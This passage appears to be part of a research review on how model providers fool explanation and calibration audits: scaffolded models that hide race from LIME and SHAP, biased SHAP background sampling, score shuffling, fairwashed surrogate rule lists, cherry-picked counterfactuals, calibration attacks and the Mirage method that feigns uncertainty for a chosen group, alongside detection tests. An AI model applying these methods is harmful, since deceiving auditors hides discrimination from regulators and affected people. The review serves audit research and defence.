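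Slack and colleagues saw SHAP spread credit in a similar way when ψ output 1 only if exactly one of two made-up features was 1. Neither feature was informative on its own, and the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. The change did not weaken the attack on LIME, which ranked the two made-up features first and second for nearly every record.

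SHAP's synthetic records are probably also harder to detect than LIME's, because one may differ from a real record in a single entry, whereas LIME's noise changes every entry.

The team also varied the detector's accuracy on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed copies and false alarms. LIME ranked race first until the score reached about 0.8, after which the attack succeeded almost completely. The attack began to work on SHAP at about 0.45, but its effect grew gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race entirely.

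The toy case suggests why LIME fails so abruptly. If the detector misses a share m of the copies on which f and ψ disagree, r gets a weight of m and u gets 1 − m. Race therefore ranks first when m is above one half and second when it is below, so a small improvement in the detector can reverse the ranking.

Changing the tools' settings gave little protection. The LIME attack worked equally well across a wide range of kernel widths and with a different distance measure. The SHAP attack, trained against a background of 10 cluster centres, worked as well against 5 or 15. Switching tools helped more, since models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

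### Did the tools make a mistake?

In the toy case, the scaffolded model outputs u on all four synthetic records, so LIME's linear model, with a weight of 1 on u, describes it perfectly there. The error comes from assuming, as every LIME user does, that the description also holds for the applicant, for whom the model uses r.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) accept that the scaffolded model uses other features on inputs unlike the real data. But they argue that an explanation of a real case should depend only on how the model behaves on real cases, so it should name the protected attribute. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside.)

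An auditor who tests a model only on realistic records avoids being fooled by scaffolding but can't tell direct discrimination from the use of a correlated feature. If every applicant from one group lives in the same postcode and nobody else does, real records can't show whether the model uses the group or the postcode. To find out, the auditor has to test synthetic records that pair the group with a different postcode.

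The attack does not hide the model's outcomes. A model that decides by race alone gives every member of one group the same answer and everyone else the opposite one. A regulator who counted the outcomes by race would see this, whatever LIME showed. The attack would be more useful to a provider whose model is only partly biased. That provider can admit that outcomes differ between groups and attribute the difference to legitimate features, and the regulator may then use SHAP to check that claim.

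### Choosing the background data

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) starts from this dispute. The company in its scenario leaves the model unchanged and doesn't need to offer a fairer-looking surrogate model in its place, because it controls the data SHAP uses for comparison.

Suppose the model scores women lower than men on average. The auditor runs SHAP on a sample of women's records, with men's records as the background. Averaged over all pairs, the attributions add up to the gap between the groups:

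Σᵢ Φᵢ = (average score of women) − (average score of men).

A large negative attribution for sex means the model uses sex directly, and the auditor will block the model. If sex gets only a small attribution, the company can argue that other features explain the gap in outcomes between men and women.

The two sides agree that the company will hand over only samples, both for privacy and because the full calculation is slow. This is realistic, since some explainers in the standard SHAP software draw 100 records at random from any larger background dataset. The company samples the women's records at random but deliberately chooses which men's records to include.

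Suppose the background consists of four men. The attributions to sex against each of them are −0.4, −0.4, −0.1 and −0.1, an average of −0.25, and the model scores the men 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. If the company hands over only the last two men, the average attribution to sex shrinks to −0.1. The men's average score is still 0.7, so the gap between the groups is unchanged. The other −0.15 is attributed to other features, where it looks harmless.

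With thousands of records, the company gives each background record j a weight ωⱼ and minimises

s · Σⱼ ωⱼ φⱼ + λ · W(ω).

Here φⱼ is the attribution to sex with record j as the background, and s is the sign of the original total, so the first term pulls the attribution towards zero. W measures how far the reweighted distribution of scores has moved from the true one, and λ sets how strongly the company prioritises avoiding detection. The company then draws its sample according to the weights.

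In this scenario the auditor has the model's scores for everyone in the dataset, and can test whether the scores in the sample look like a random draw from the full set. Laberge and colleagues gave the auditor two standard statistical tests with a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%. But the company knows which tests the auditor will use, so it runs them itself 100 times for each value of λ and keeps only weights that rarely trigger them.

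The auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud across 46 attacks on models for four datasets. The median attack cut the attribution to the sensitive feature by about 90% on COMPAS and on a Portuguese bank's marketing data. On American census incomes and on Communities and Crime, the median cut was about 50%, although the best attack on each reached 90%. In one census example, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative. Repeatedly drawing honest samples for the same length of time, then keeping the one that gave the sensitive feature the smallest attribution, reduced the attribution much less, because the averages hardly vary between random samples.

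If the auditor reruns SHAP on the sample, the results will match the company's figures, because the model and the software are both genuine. Reproducing an attribution is therefore weak evidence that it has not been manipulated. However, the fraud escaped detection by an auditor who could check only the scores. Someone with the other columns of the full dataset might notice that the chosen men were unusual in some other way. The attack also handles only one sensitive feature at a time, apart from preliminary results for several, and applies only to the common version of SHAP that fills in unknown features without regard to their correlations.

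### Giving people one another's scores

Some attackers have neither the training data nor control over SHAP's background data. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) considers a broker that hosts someone else's model and passes its scores to customers. The broker adds a program that takes the model's scores for a batch of people and reassigns them within the batch according to a protected feature. Unlike the attacks described so far, this one is meant to change the decisions, and it can introduce discrimination even if the underlying model is fair.

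In the harshest version, men get the highest scores in the batch and women get the rest. A milder version assigns each score by a weighted coin toss, and another swaps the scores of a woman and a man whenever she ranks directly above him.

Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values cannot detect this. Shapley values compare a model's average outputs with and without a feature. If a woman scores 0.9 and a man 0.7, the average is 0.8, and swapping their scores leaves it at 0.8. The feature that determines whether the scores are swapped therefore gets a Shapley value of zero.

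The same paper shows why the tools in use may still catch it. For a linear model, the attributions for each person must add up to the difference between that person's score and the average. The other features' contributions haven't changed, so the protected feature has to absorb whatever the person gained or lost:

attribution to the protected feature = new score − old score.

In the example, that is −0.2 for the woman and +0.2 for the man. The zero result therefore holds only when the scores are treated as a batch average, not when one person's score is explained. In practice, Yuan and Dasgupta found that SHAP implementations varied in how well they detected the shuffling. The wrapper also cannot shuffle scores when a batch contains only one person, so an auditor could submit people one at a time, then together, and compare the two sets of scores.

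Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, tried to remove these traces by replacing one conspicuous reshuffle with many small random moves, a method they call identity re-association. Their program ranks people by score and passes down the list several times. Whenever someone from one group is directly above someone from the other, it swaps their identities with a set probability and leaves the scores in place. A second version lets a person drop several places at once.

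The program also has a different aim, which is to make an unfair model look fair. On diabetes records from Bangladesh, a logistic regression model gave men and women favourable outcomes at rates that differed by 0.47. Ten passes with a probability of 0.25 brought the reported difference to −0.01. After the attacks, SHAP's attribution for gender on these data was effectively zero.

If the program alters only the log that an auditor reads, the log is false and the real decisions are as unequal as before. If people receive the exchanged scores, the gap between the groups has closed, and the deception is about who got which score and why.

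The evidence is thin in either case. The two datasets have 520 and 1,000 records, and Khan and Khan tested on a fifth of each. On German Credit with a neural network, five of the six reported settings widened the gap between the sexes, which had started at only −0.06. The diabetes setting that almost closed the gap in outcomes also moved another measure, which compares the groups' rates of true and false positives, from 0.03 to −0.26. An auditor who knew the patients' real diagnoses and checked both measures would have had reason to be suspicious. Khan and Khan also do not explain how their near-zero attributions fit with the way SHAP estimates its values. Under Yuan and Dasgupta's linear formula, a large change in someone's score should have shown up in the attributions. Khan and Khan did not test a defence.

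### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector accuracy, so an obvious response is to combine them. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME and SHAP values. They first repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, partly with the original code, and got nearly identical results. Their combined score exposed the bias in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Beyond that, its success rate declined gradually, whereas that of LIME alone had dropped sharply.

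These tests used detectors trained against LIME or against SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they trained none against SHLIME, which makes the comparison unfair to the original tools. An attacker who knew about SHLIME could train one detector on both kinds of synthetic record.

Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values may even make the attacker's job easier, because a zero from either method makes the product zero. In the COMPAS example above, LIME's coefficient for race after the attack was 0.0, so the product would be zero even if SHAP had identified race correctly. In that case, printing the two results side by side would at least have shown the auditor that they disagreed. Multiplying also loses the direction of an effect, since two negative values give a positive product.

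### Testing explanations on real records only

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check called AXE that never queries the model on a synthetic record. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the real records most similar to the applicant on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those records to predict its output for the applicant. The score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction is right. In the toy case, an explanation that names r would score 100%, because everyone with the same r got the same decision, while one that names u would do little better than a coin toss.

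The team rebuilt the scaffolded models for the same three datasets, which gave ten comparisons. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and some naming a decoy. The correct explanation always scored higher, between 0.955 and 1.000, while the decoys scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Two older metrics, which alter features and measure how much the output changes, did worse: one failed in three of the ten comparisons and the other in seven. Both test the model on synthetic records, so a model built to fool LIME or SHAP can fool them too.

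In 2026, Rawal and colleagues called AXE "invulnerable" to this attack. That is fair for scaffolding, because a scaffolded model gives deceptive outputs only on synthetic records, and a provider could change its AXE score only by changing decisions about real people. But the test was easy, because the rebuilt models decided almost entirely by the protected feature, and those built to fool SHAP apparently did so more consistently than the originals had. On Communities and Crime, the original SHAP-fooling model agreed with the race-only rule in 75% of cases, whereas race predicted 98.5% of the rebuilt model's outputs. For a model like that, a table of decisions by race would have shown as much as AXE did.

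AXE also needs a second explanation to compare with the provider's. An auditor who has only the provider's explanation and its score of 0.74 can't conclude much. Rawal and colleagues scored four standard explanation methods on a single prediction by an ordinary diabetes model and got 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, even though no attacker was involved.

A provider that knew an auditor would use AXE could name a correlated feature in the explanation instead of race. AXE uses only the records, the model's outputs and the explanation, so it can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses a postcode that perfectly matches race. An explanation that named the postcode would score as well as one that named race, whichever the model used. The provider could also choose which records to supply, as the company in Laberge and colleagues' scenario did, because AXE treats the dataset it receives as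 representative of the people the model will be used on.

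## Can an explanation agree with a model's decisions and still hide their basis?

An explanation can match every decision a model makes and still name the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that are always equal. Call the permitted feature x₁ and the forbidden one x₂, and suppose that x₂ = x₁ for every person. The model B and the explanation E are

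B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model uses only a forbidden feature and its explanation mentions only a permitted one. If the two features are always equal, the model and the explanation give everyone the same answer, so the explanation has a fidelity of 100%. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads a user to trust a model she would reject if she saw how it works, or to reject one she would trust.

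An explanation can hide a model's use of one feature by citing another that closely matches it, even though real features seldom match perfectly. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants, 50 from each of two ethnic groups, and its model approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B. In group A, 47 applicants live in a northern postcode and three in a southern one. In group B, 48 live in the south and two in the north. The rule "approve the north, refuse the south" reproduces 95 of the model's 100 decisions without mentioning ethnic group. The five decisions it gets wrong are the only evidence in the data that the model uses group and not postcode, and at 95% fidelity they look like ordinary error.

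Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect matches. They assume that a user trusts a model if its explanation lists the features she wants, omits the ones she objects to, and has high enough fidelity. A misleading explanation of an untrustworthy model then exists whenever

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

Here L is the share of cases on which the model and its best readable explanation disagree when the explanation can use every feature. ε_R is the disagreement between the model and its closest imitation that uses only acceptable features. Making that imitation readable, still without the forbidden features, adds a further error of ε_A, and ε₊ is the most disagreement the user will tolerate. If L, ε_R and ε_A are 1%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the left side is 4.5%, so a user who accepts 95% fidelity can be misled.

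To test this, the researchers built a bail model from the records of about 32,000 American defendants. It used race and gender, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They then searched for a short set of if-then rules that imitated the model. The rules could not mention race or gender, and the search gave a bonus for each feature that law students considered relevant. The resulting rules agreed with the model on 98.2% of test cases, and most of the students who saw them as an explanation said they would trust the model. An explanation allowed to mention race and gender agreed on 98.9%, so leaving them out lowered agreement by 0.7 percentage points.

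### Searching for a surrogate that looks fair

The postcode rule hides the feature the model uses, but it still shows most of the gap in approval rates between the groups. The rule approves 94% of group A and 4% of group B, a gap of 90 percentage points, compared with 100 for the model. To hide the gap too, the provider needs a surrogate that treats the groups more equally than the model does.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced the term for this practice and automated it. They imagine a company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a readable surrogate in place of its model. Their program, LaundryML, needs only the model's answers for the people whose decisions are in dispute, whom they call the suing group. It searches for rule lists, in which the first if-then rule that applies to a person decides the case. Each list gets a score, and lower is better:

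(1 − β) · (disagreement with the model) + β · (unfairness) + λK.

K is the number of rules, λ is the penalty for each one, and β is the weight given to fairness. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, a measure known as demographic parity. Suppose one list disagrees with the model on 3% of cases and has a gap of 0.20, while another of the same length disagrees on 5% and has a gap of 0.06. An honest search sets β = 0 and selects the first list. With β = 0.5, the scores before the length penalty are 0.115 and 0.055, so the search selects the second list, which has the lower score. LaundryML then removes one of the selected list's conditions and searches again, which gives the provider a collection of lists to choose from.

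A second version explains the decision about one person. It fits a rule list to people similar to her, and the list must look fair among them. To count as faithful, the list only has to give her the same answer as the model, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the model across a whole population. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues argued that European data protection law required explanations without defining a valid one, and that a dishonest company could exploit the missing definition.

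High fidelity limits how much a surrogate can hide, but the limit depends on the size of the groups. With two equal groups, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on 5% of cases can narrow the gap in approval rates by at most 10 percentage points. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of applicants, all of those disagreements could fall within it and move its approval rate by 50 points. Discrimination against a small minority is therefore easier to hide. Fidelity also means little when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. If the model refuses 90 of 100 applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" has a fidelity of 90% and shows no gap between the groups.

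### Other people and other models

An auditor might try to expose such a surrogate by testing it on people the provider hadn't prepared for. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, several kinds of model and four measures of fairness. They first looked for logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained.

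| Dataset | Groups compared | Model's own gap in positive predictions | Fidelity of the fairer surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American census incomes | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Portuguese bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and all others | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | African-American and Caucasian defendants | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Taiwanese credit card defaults | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

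The credit card result is weak evidence, since those models had almost no gap for an explanation to hide. On COMPAS, the surrogate's 81% fidelity would not identify the dishonest provider. An auditor could object that it leaves nearly a fifth of the decisions unexplained, but surrogates built without any fairness constraint had only slightly higher fidelity.

Aïvodji and colleagues also tested the surrogates on people the provider had never seen, using 16.5% of each dataset that they had held back. They found a similar trade-off between fidelity and unfairness, and only a fraction of the surrogates lost enough fidelity to arouse suspicion. A provider can therefore prepare an explanation for people who complain now and reuse it when others complain later.

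Many surrogates also agreed closely with a new model when the original was replaced. On the census data, one surrogate built with the gap in false-positive rates capped at 0.05 agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases, and with three other kinds of model on 94%, 95% and 93%. Some other combinations did not transfer under the unfairness limit. Part of the success follows from arithmetic. If a surrogate matches the old model on 95% of cases, and the old model matches the new one on 96%, the surrogate must match the new one on at least 91%.

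Aïvodji and colleagues therefore suggest asking how fair a surrogate with a given fidelity could be made to look. The range of apparent fairness was wide on the census data and narrower on COMPAS. Where the range is wide, an auditor learns little from a surrogate that looks fair. They also guessed that a fairwashed surrogate might have low fidelity within particular subgroups even when its overall fidelity was high.

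### What the subgroup test can detect

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned that idea into a test. It also presented a theorem about how much a surrogate understates the model's gap. The theorem assumes yes-or-no decisions, two groups, demographic parity, and a surrogate no less fair than the model. Later writers have misread it as saying that fairwashing is undetectable.

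Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate reproduces, and F the share of its refusals that the surrogate turns into approvals. If both rates are the same in the two groups, then

understatement = (model's gap) · (1 − T + F).

With T = 0.95, F = 0.05 and a gap of 20 points, the surrogate understates the gap by 2 points, although nobody intended it. Shamsabadi and colleagues go too far in concluding that, apart from trivial cases, any surrogate of an unfair model must understate its unfairness. Errors can cancel out when their rates differ between groups. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A surrogate that wrongly refuses three people and wrongly approves three in each group still shows a 20-point gap. But the formula does show why a surrogate that looks a little fairer than the model is not proof of fraud.

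The second half of the theorem is more encouraging for auditors, because it means that comparing T and F between the groups is enough to detect fairwashing. Two surrogates of the same model illustrate this.

| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in A and B (model: 60 and 40) | 59 and 41 | 55 and 45 |
| Gap (model: 20 points) | 18 points | 10 points |
| Fidelity in each group | 95% | 95% |
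| Approvals reproduced in A | 57 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Approvals reproduced in B | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Refusals turned into approvals in A | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Refusals turned into approvals in B | 3 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

An auditor who checked only the fidelity within each group would find 95% in every group. The fairwashed surrogate differs in the direction of its errors, which always go against members of group A and in favour of members of group B. The test, FRAUD-Detect, compares the groups' error rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. It requires no access to the model, only the surrogate, the records of the people who complained, and the decisions made about them.

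Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on COMPAS, census income and bank marketing data. The divergence differed between honest and fairwashed surrogates, sometimes by 0.6 or more. A provider trying to evade the test could not get the surrogate's gap below 10 points. But the COMPAS models in the 2021 experiments had gaps of 24 to 28 points, so a provider with a similar model could still hide more than half of its gap if it got the surrogate's gap close to 10 points.

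The test also cannot detect that Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation is misleading, because a surrogate with perfect fidelity makes no errors to compare. The surrogate correctly reproduces the gap between the groups and is wrong only about which feature produced it.

FRAUD-Detect also depends on the auditor having the model's real decisions, so it collects them from the people affected. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers a platform that falsifies the decisions it gives the auditor. In its worked example, once the manipulation rate passed 32%, an auditor with no other data wrongly found the platform compliant, and the paper proves that such an auditor cannot avoid this mistake. When the auditor had a second source, the two sources contradicted each other more as the manipulation increased.

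### Choosing among true counterfactuals

A provider can also mislead people with true explanations. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the decision, as in "you would have been approved if you had earned €3,000 more". Several such explanations may be valid for the same person, and the provider can pick one that leaves out a sensitive feature.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a procedure fixed in advance, which consists of the models, the search methods and a criterion for ranking the results. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced a higher-ranked one.

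In their example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank's search finds five valid counterfactuals, including these two:

| She would have been approved with | Features changed | Distance from her record |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000, as a man | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job, at age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank's criterion is the fewest changes, it should report the first explanation. Reporting the second to avoid mentioning gender is cherry-picking. But the bank can look at the candidate explanations and then announce that it ranks them by distance, another standard criterion, which favors the second. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance, which means withholding part of the real procedure, or reporting it selectively, so that the chosen explanation appears to follow the rules.

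They used census income data to test how well an auditor could detect this. The provider ran DiCE, a common search program, ten times for each person and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code, the random seeds and the stated criterion. Rerunning the search showed that the provider had passed over closer candidates when the criterion was distance, but ties between candidates hid the selection when it was the number of changes. The auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and 8 in the first 100. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the selection 43% of the time, and the auditor would need about 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy.

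The auditor was worse off without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs with varying seeds. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could change only the non-sensitive ones. The restricted run needed fewer changes on average in 25 pairs, so its censored explanations looked better by the stated criterion. This happens because DiCE's random search stops at the first counterfactual that works, even if a simpler one exists.

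Cherry-picking is hard to detect from the quality of the explanations, which is the measure these experiments use. An auditor who could query the model could instead change only the sex on each record and see whether the decision changed. People who have only their own explanations cannot do this. Hinns and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the model, the search method or the criterion, any counterfactual could be the top-ranked one, so nobody can show that it was cherry-picked.

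Knowing something about the model can help people detect manipulated explanations. Suppose a bank claims to use a linear model, but its counterfactual explanations say that women needed to earn more than €50,000 and men needed to earn less. A linear model gives income the same direction of effect for everyone, so the bank must have misdescribed its procedure. The contradiction doesn't show which explanations the bank withheld.

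### A claimed limit on all post-hoc explanations

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, make the much broader claim that any post-hoc method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs is "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Their proposition is that for any such method, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive the same explanations. Their argument relies on a scaffolded model, which behaves like a fair one whenever the method queries it.

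The argument works only if the method's queries never include the cases on which the model discriminates, so it does not apply to checks on real records. The definition of fairness is also a problem. Popoola and Sheppard call a model's explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Under this definition, if two models receive identical explanations for every person, one can't be fair and the other unfair.

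They overstate what several of the works they cite prove. One of their tables lists the paper by Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility", but that paper offers a detector and doesn't prove that detection is impossible. They also say the 2021 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues proves that fairwashing remains possible when a model's predictions are public, but that paper's evidence is experimental.

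Popoola and Sheppard contradict themselves about Anders and colleagues' 2020 work on gradient maps. In their introduction, they call it an impossibility result for post-hoc methods, but in a later section they say it shows specific attacks and no universal theorem. Anders and colleagues do prove a theorem, but it concerns gradient-based maps, which require access to the model's derivatives. They also propose a post-hoc repair, although Popoola and Sheppard cite their work as proof that the post-hoc approach cannot be repaired.

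Their warning that auditors shouldn't treat a clean explanation as proof that a model is fair is better supported, although they say the auditor gets "a lower bound on procedural fairness" instead. A lower bound would be a guarantee, and an audit that can miss discrimination doesn't provide one. For audits that look only at real cases, Lakkaraju and Bastani's example of two equal features is enough to justify the warning without a general impossibility theorem.

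## How can a confidence display be falsified, and do people follow it?

A model provider can easily falsify a confidence display by rescaling the logits or showing a different number on the screen. More elaborate attacks exist because outsiders control neither the logits nor the screen, and because a provider may want to change the scores for only some people.

### Altering the input

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82 each, and 82 of them are right. Its calibration error is 0. An attacker then alters the inputs so that every answer stays the same but every score rises to 0.99. Accuracy is still 82%, but the calibration error is now 0.99 − 0.82 = 0.17. An engineer who monitors only accuracy won't notice that the 18 wrong answers are now shown to reviewers with 99% confidence.

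Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, built four attacks of this kind on image classifiers. Write pₖ for the model's confidence in its predicted class k. The overconfidence attack minimises

1 − pₖ,

and the underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the runner-up,

pₖ − (the highest pⱼ among the other classes).

In both cases the search rejects any change to the image that would alter the predicted class. The random confidence attack picks a random target score for each image and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme but are a very poor guide to whether the prediction is right. The maximum miscalibration attack raises the confidence of wrong answers and lowers that of right ones, so the attacker has to know the true answers.

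In the example of 100 answers, these are the largest errors the attacks could cause if the model chooses between two classes, where confidence can't fall below 0.5:

| Attack | Confidence of the 82 right answers | Confidence of the 18 wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Underconfidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

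The last figure follows from a limit that Obadinma and colleagues prove. For a model with accuracy q and K classes, the attack can raise the calibration error to at most 1 − q/K, which here is 1 − 0.82/2 = 0.59.

For their main experiments, they adapted Square Attack, which changes small square patches of the image at random positions and keeps those that help the attack. It needs only the model's output scores. They used 500 test images from each of three datasets, changed no pixel value by more than 0.05, and allowed 1,000 attempts per image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, they attacked ResNet-50, a standard network that was 88.1% accurate, and a vision transformer that was 93.5% accurate.

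| | ResNet-50: average confidence | ResNet-50: calibration error | Transformer: average confidence | Transformer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 91.6% | 0.052 | 88.2% | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 40.4% | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 43.1% | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 47.1% | 0.549 |

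The overconfidence attack reduced the transformer's calibration error. The transformer's average confidence had been lower than its accuracy, so raising its scores brought the two closer together, even though it also made wrong answers look more certain. Calibration error is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack could mislead a reviewer. When a model is right 97% of the time, raising every score to 100% adds very little to the calibration error, even though the 3% of answers that a reviewer most needs to catch now also show 100% confidence.

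Lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For images that ResNet-50 had classified with about 90% confidence, Obadinma and colleagues needed 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For the transformer, they needed 20 and 884. An attacker who can't query the target can prepare images on another model, but the effect is weaker. Images prepared on the transformer raised ResNet-50's calibration error from about 0.05 to 0.10, or to 0.20 when the attacker used the transformer's derivatives.

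The harm depends on how an organisation uses the scores. If a system sends only low-confidence cases to a person, an overconfidence attack can raise a wrong answer's score above the threshold, so no reviewer sees it. An underconfidence attack lowers the scores of correct answers, so reviewers are sent large numbers of cases that the model had answered correctly.

A reviewer is unlikely to detect falsified confidence from a heat map. Obadinma and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for images whose confidence had moved by at least ten points, and the few representative maps they show hardly changed, especially under the overconfidence attack. The attacks on saliency maps did the opposite, changing the map while leaving the confidence nearly the same.

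Software that looks for altered images also did worse than usual. One detector, SpectralDefense, was 98% accurate against the ordinary Square Attack, which is designed to change the network's answer. It was 65.5% accurate against the underconfidence version and only 50.5%, no better than guessing, against the overconfidence version. On German traffic signs, however, it was at least 93% accurate against versions of the attack that used the network's derivatives.

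Ordinary recalibration does not help much, because engineers tune it on clean images. With temperature scaling, ResNet-50's calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 0.64 after the maximum miscalibration attack. Training on attacked images reduced the error to 0.43 but lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. The team's own defence, compression scaling, reduced it to 0.22. This method is based on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident, and it maps all scores into the top of the range, mostly the highest three or four of 15 bins. With that setting, the display could never show less than about 73%. The defence largely preserves the order of the scores, so an organisation could still send the lowest-ranked cases to a person, but a reviewer who saw only one case would learn little from its score.

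### Guaranteeing a worst case

Defences that withstand known attacks may fail against new ones, so Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a mathematical limit on the damage. They first attacked a ResNet-50 classifying ImageNet photographs. Changing each pixel value by at most 2 on the usual 256-level scale raised the network's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its answers. In a version trained to resist attacks on its answers, the error started higher, at 9.0%, but rose only to 13.5%.

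They also describe an attacker who wants the miscalibration to be noticed. A lender that uses confidence scores to price credit should monitor their calibration and may withdraw the model if the calibration deteriorates. By spoiling the calibration, the attacker can force the lender to shut the system down.

The guarantee starts from Gaussian smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. For each input, existing theory gives a distance within which no alteration can change the answer, and lower and upper limits, l and u, on the confidence. Emde and colleagues combine these individual limits into a limit for a whole set of answers.

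This is simple for the Brier score, a measure that averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker does most damage by pushing every right answer to its lower limit and every wrong answer to its upper limit:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ (1 − lₙ)² over right answers + Σ uₙ² over wrong answers ].

If an attacker can move each score in the earlier example of 100 answers at 0.82 to anywhere between 0.72 and 0.92, the Brier score can rise from 0.148 to at most 0.82 × 0.28² + 0.18 × 0.92² = 0.217. This happens when the attacker lowers every correct answer's score to 0.72 and raises every wrong answer's score to 0.92.

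Calibration error is harder to bound because errors in opposite directions within one bin cancel out. If 82% of answers are right, with confidence 0.72, and the rest are wrong, with confidence 0.92, the usual 15 bins separate the two groups and the error is 0.82 × 0.28 + 0.18 × 0.92 = 0.395. If one wide bin held both groups, its average confidence would be 0.756 and its accuracy 0.82, so the error would be only 0.064. The attacker therefore has to choose a bin for each answer as well as a score. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with some yes-or-no choices. They solve it approximately, so they call the result an approximate certificate. The figure will be too low if the search misses the worst arrangement.

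They also train networks on the attacks they find, and report that this can improve the certified calibration. These methods protect an honest provider against outsiders who make small changes to inputs, but they do not limit how the provider itself can change the scores.

### Sending a chosen group to review

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that lowers its own model's confidence. For example, a lender may want to turn away a certain group of applicants but fear the regulator. Instead of refusing them, it makes its model report uncertainty about them, then sends them into a slow review or asks for more documents until many give up. The regulator sees few refusals, and declining to decide doubtful cases looks responsible.

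Their attack, Mirage, continues the training of an ordinary model with two different losses. For records outside the chosen group, the model trains on the usual classification loss. For records inside the group, training pulls the model's output towards a nearly even distribution that still favours the correct class:

correct class: ε + (1 − ε)/C,

every other class: (1 − ε)/C,

where C is the number of classes and ε is the bias towards the right answer. The loss measures the distance from this target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

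With two classes and a bias of 0.2, the correct class gets a confidence of 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts approval for an applicant with a confidence of 0.95, and the bank abstains when confidence is below 0.7. After Mirage, the model still predicts approval, but at 0.6, so the screen shows "uncertain". The bank keeps an accurate model for its own use, and an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

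Rabanser and colleagues prove that a provider can do something similar to any feed-forward network. The provider adds neurons that detect inputs in a chosen region, such as ages and incomes within certain limits, and add a constant to the logits there. Outputs for all other inputs stay the same. Fine control requires a great many neurons, so Mirage uses training instead.

In their experiments, they calibrated each model by temperature scaling before applying the attack. The groups they targeted were arbitrary choices for testing.

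| Data | Group with lowered confidence | Group's share of the data | Accuracy in the group, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
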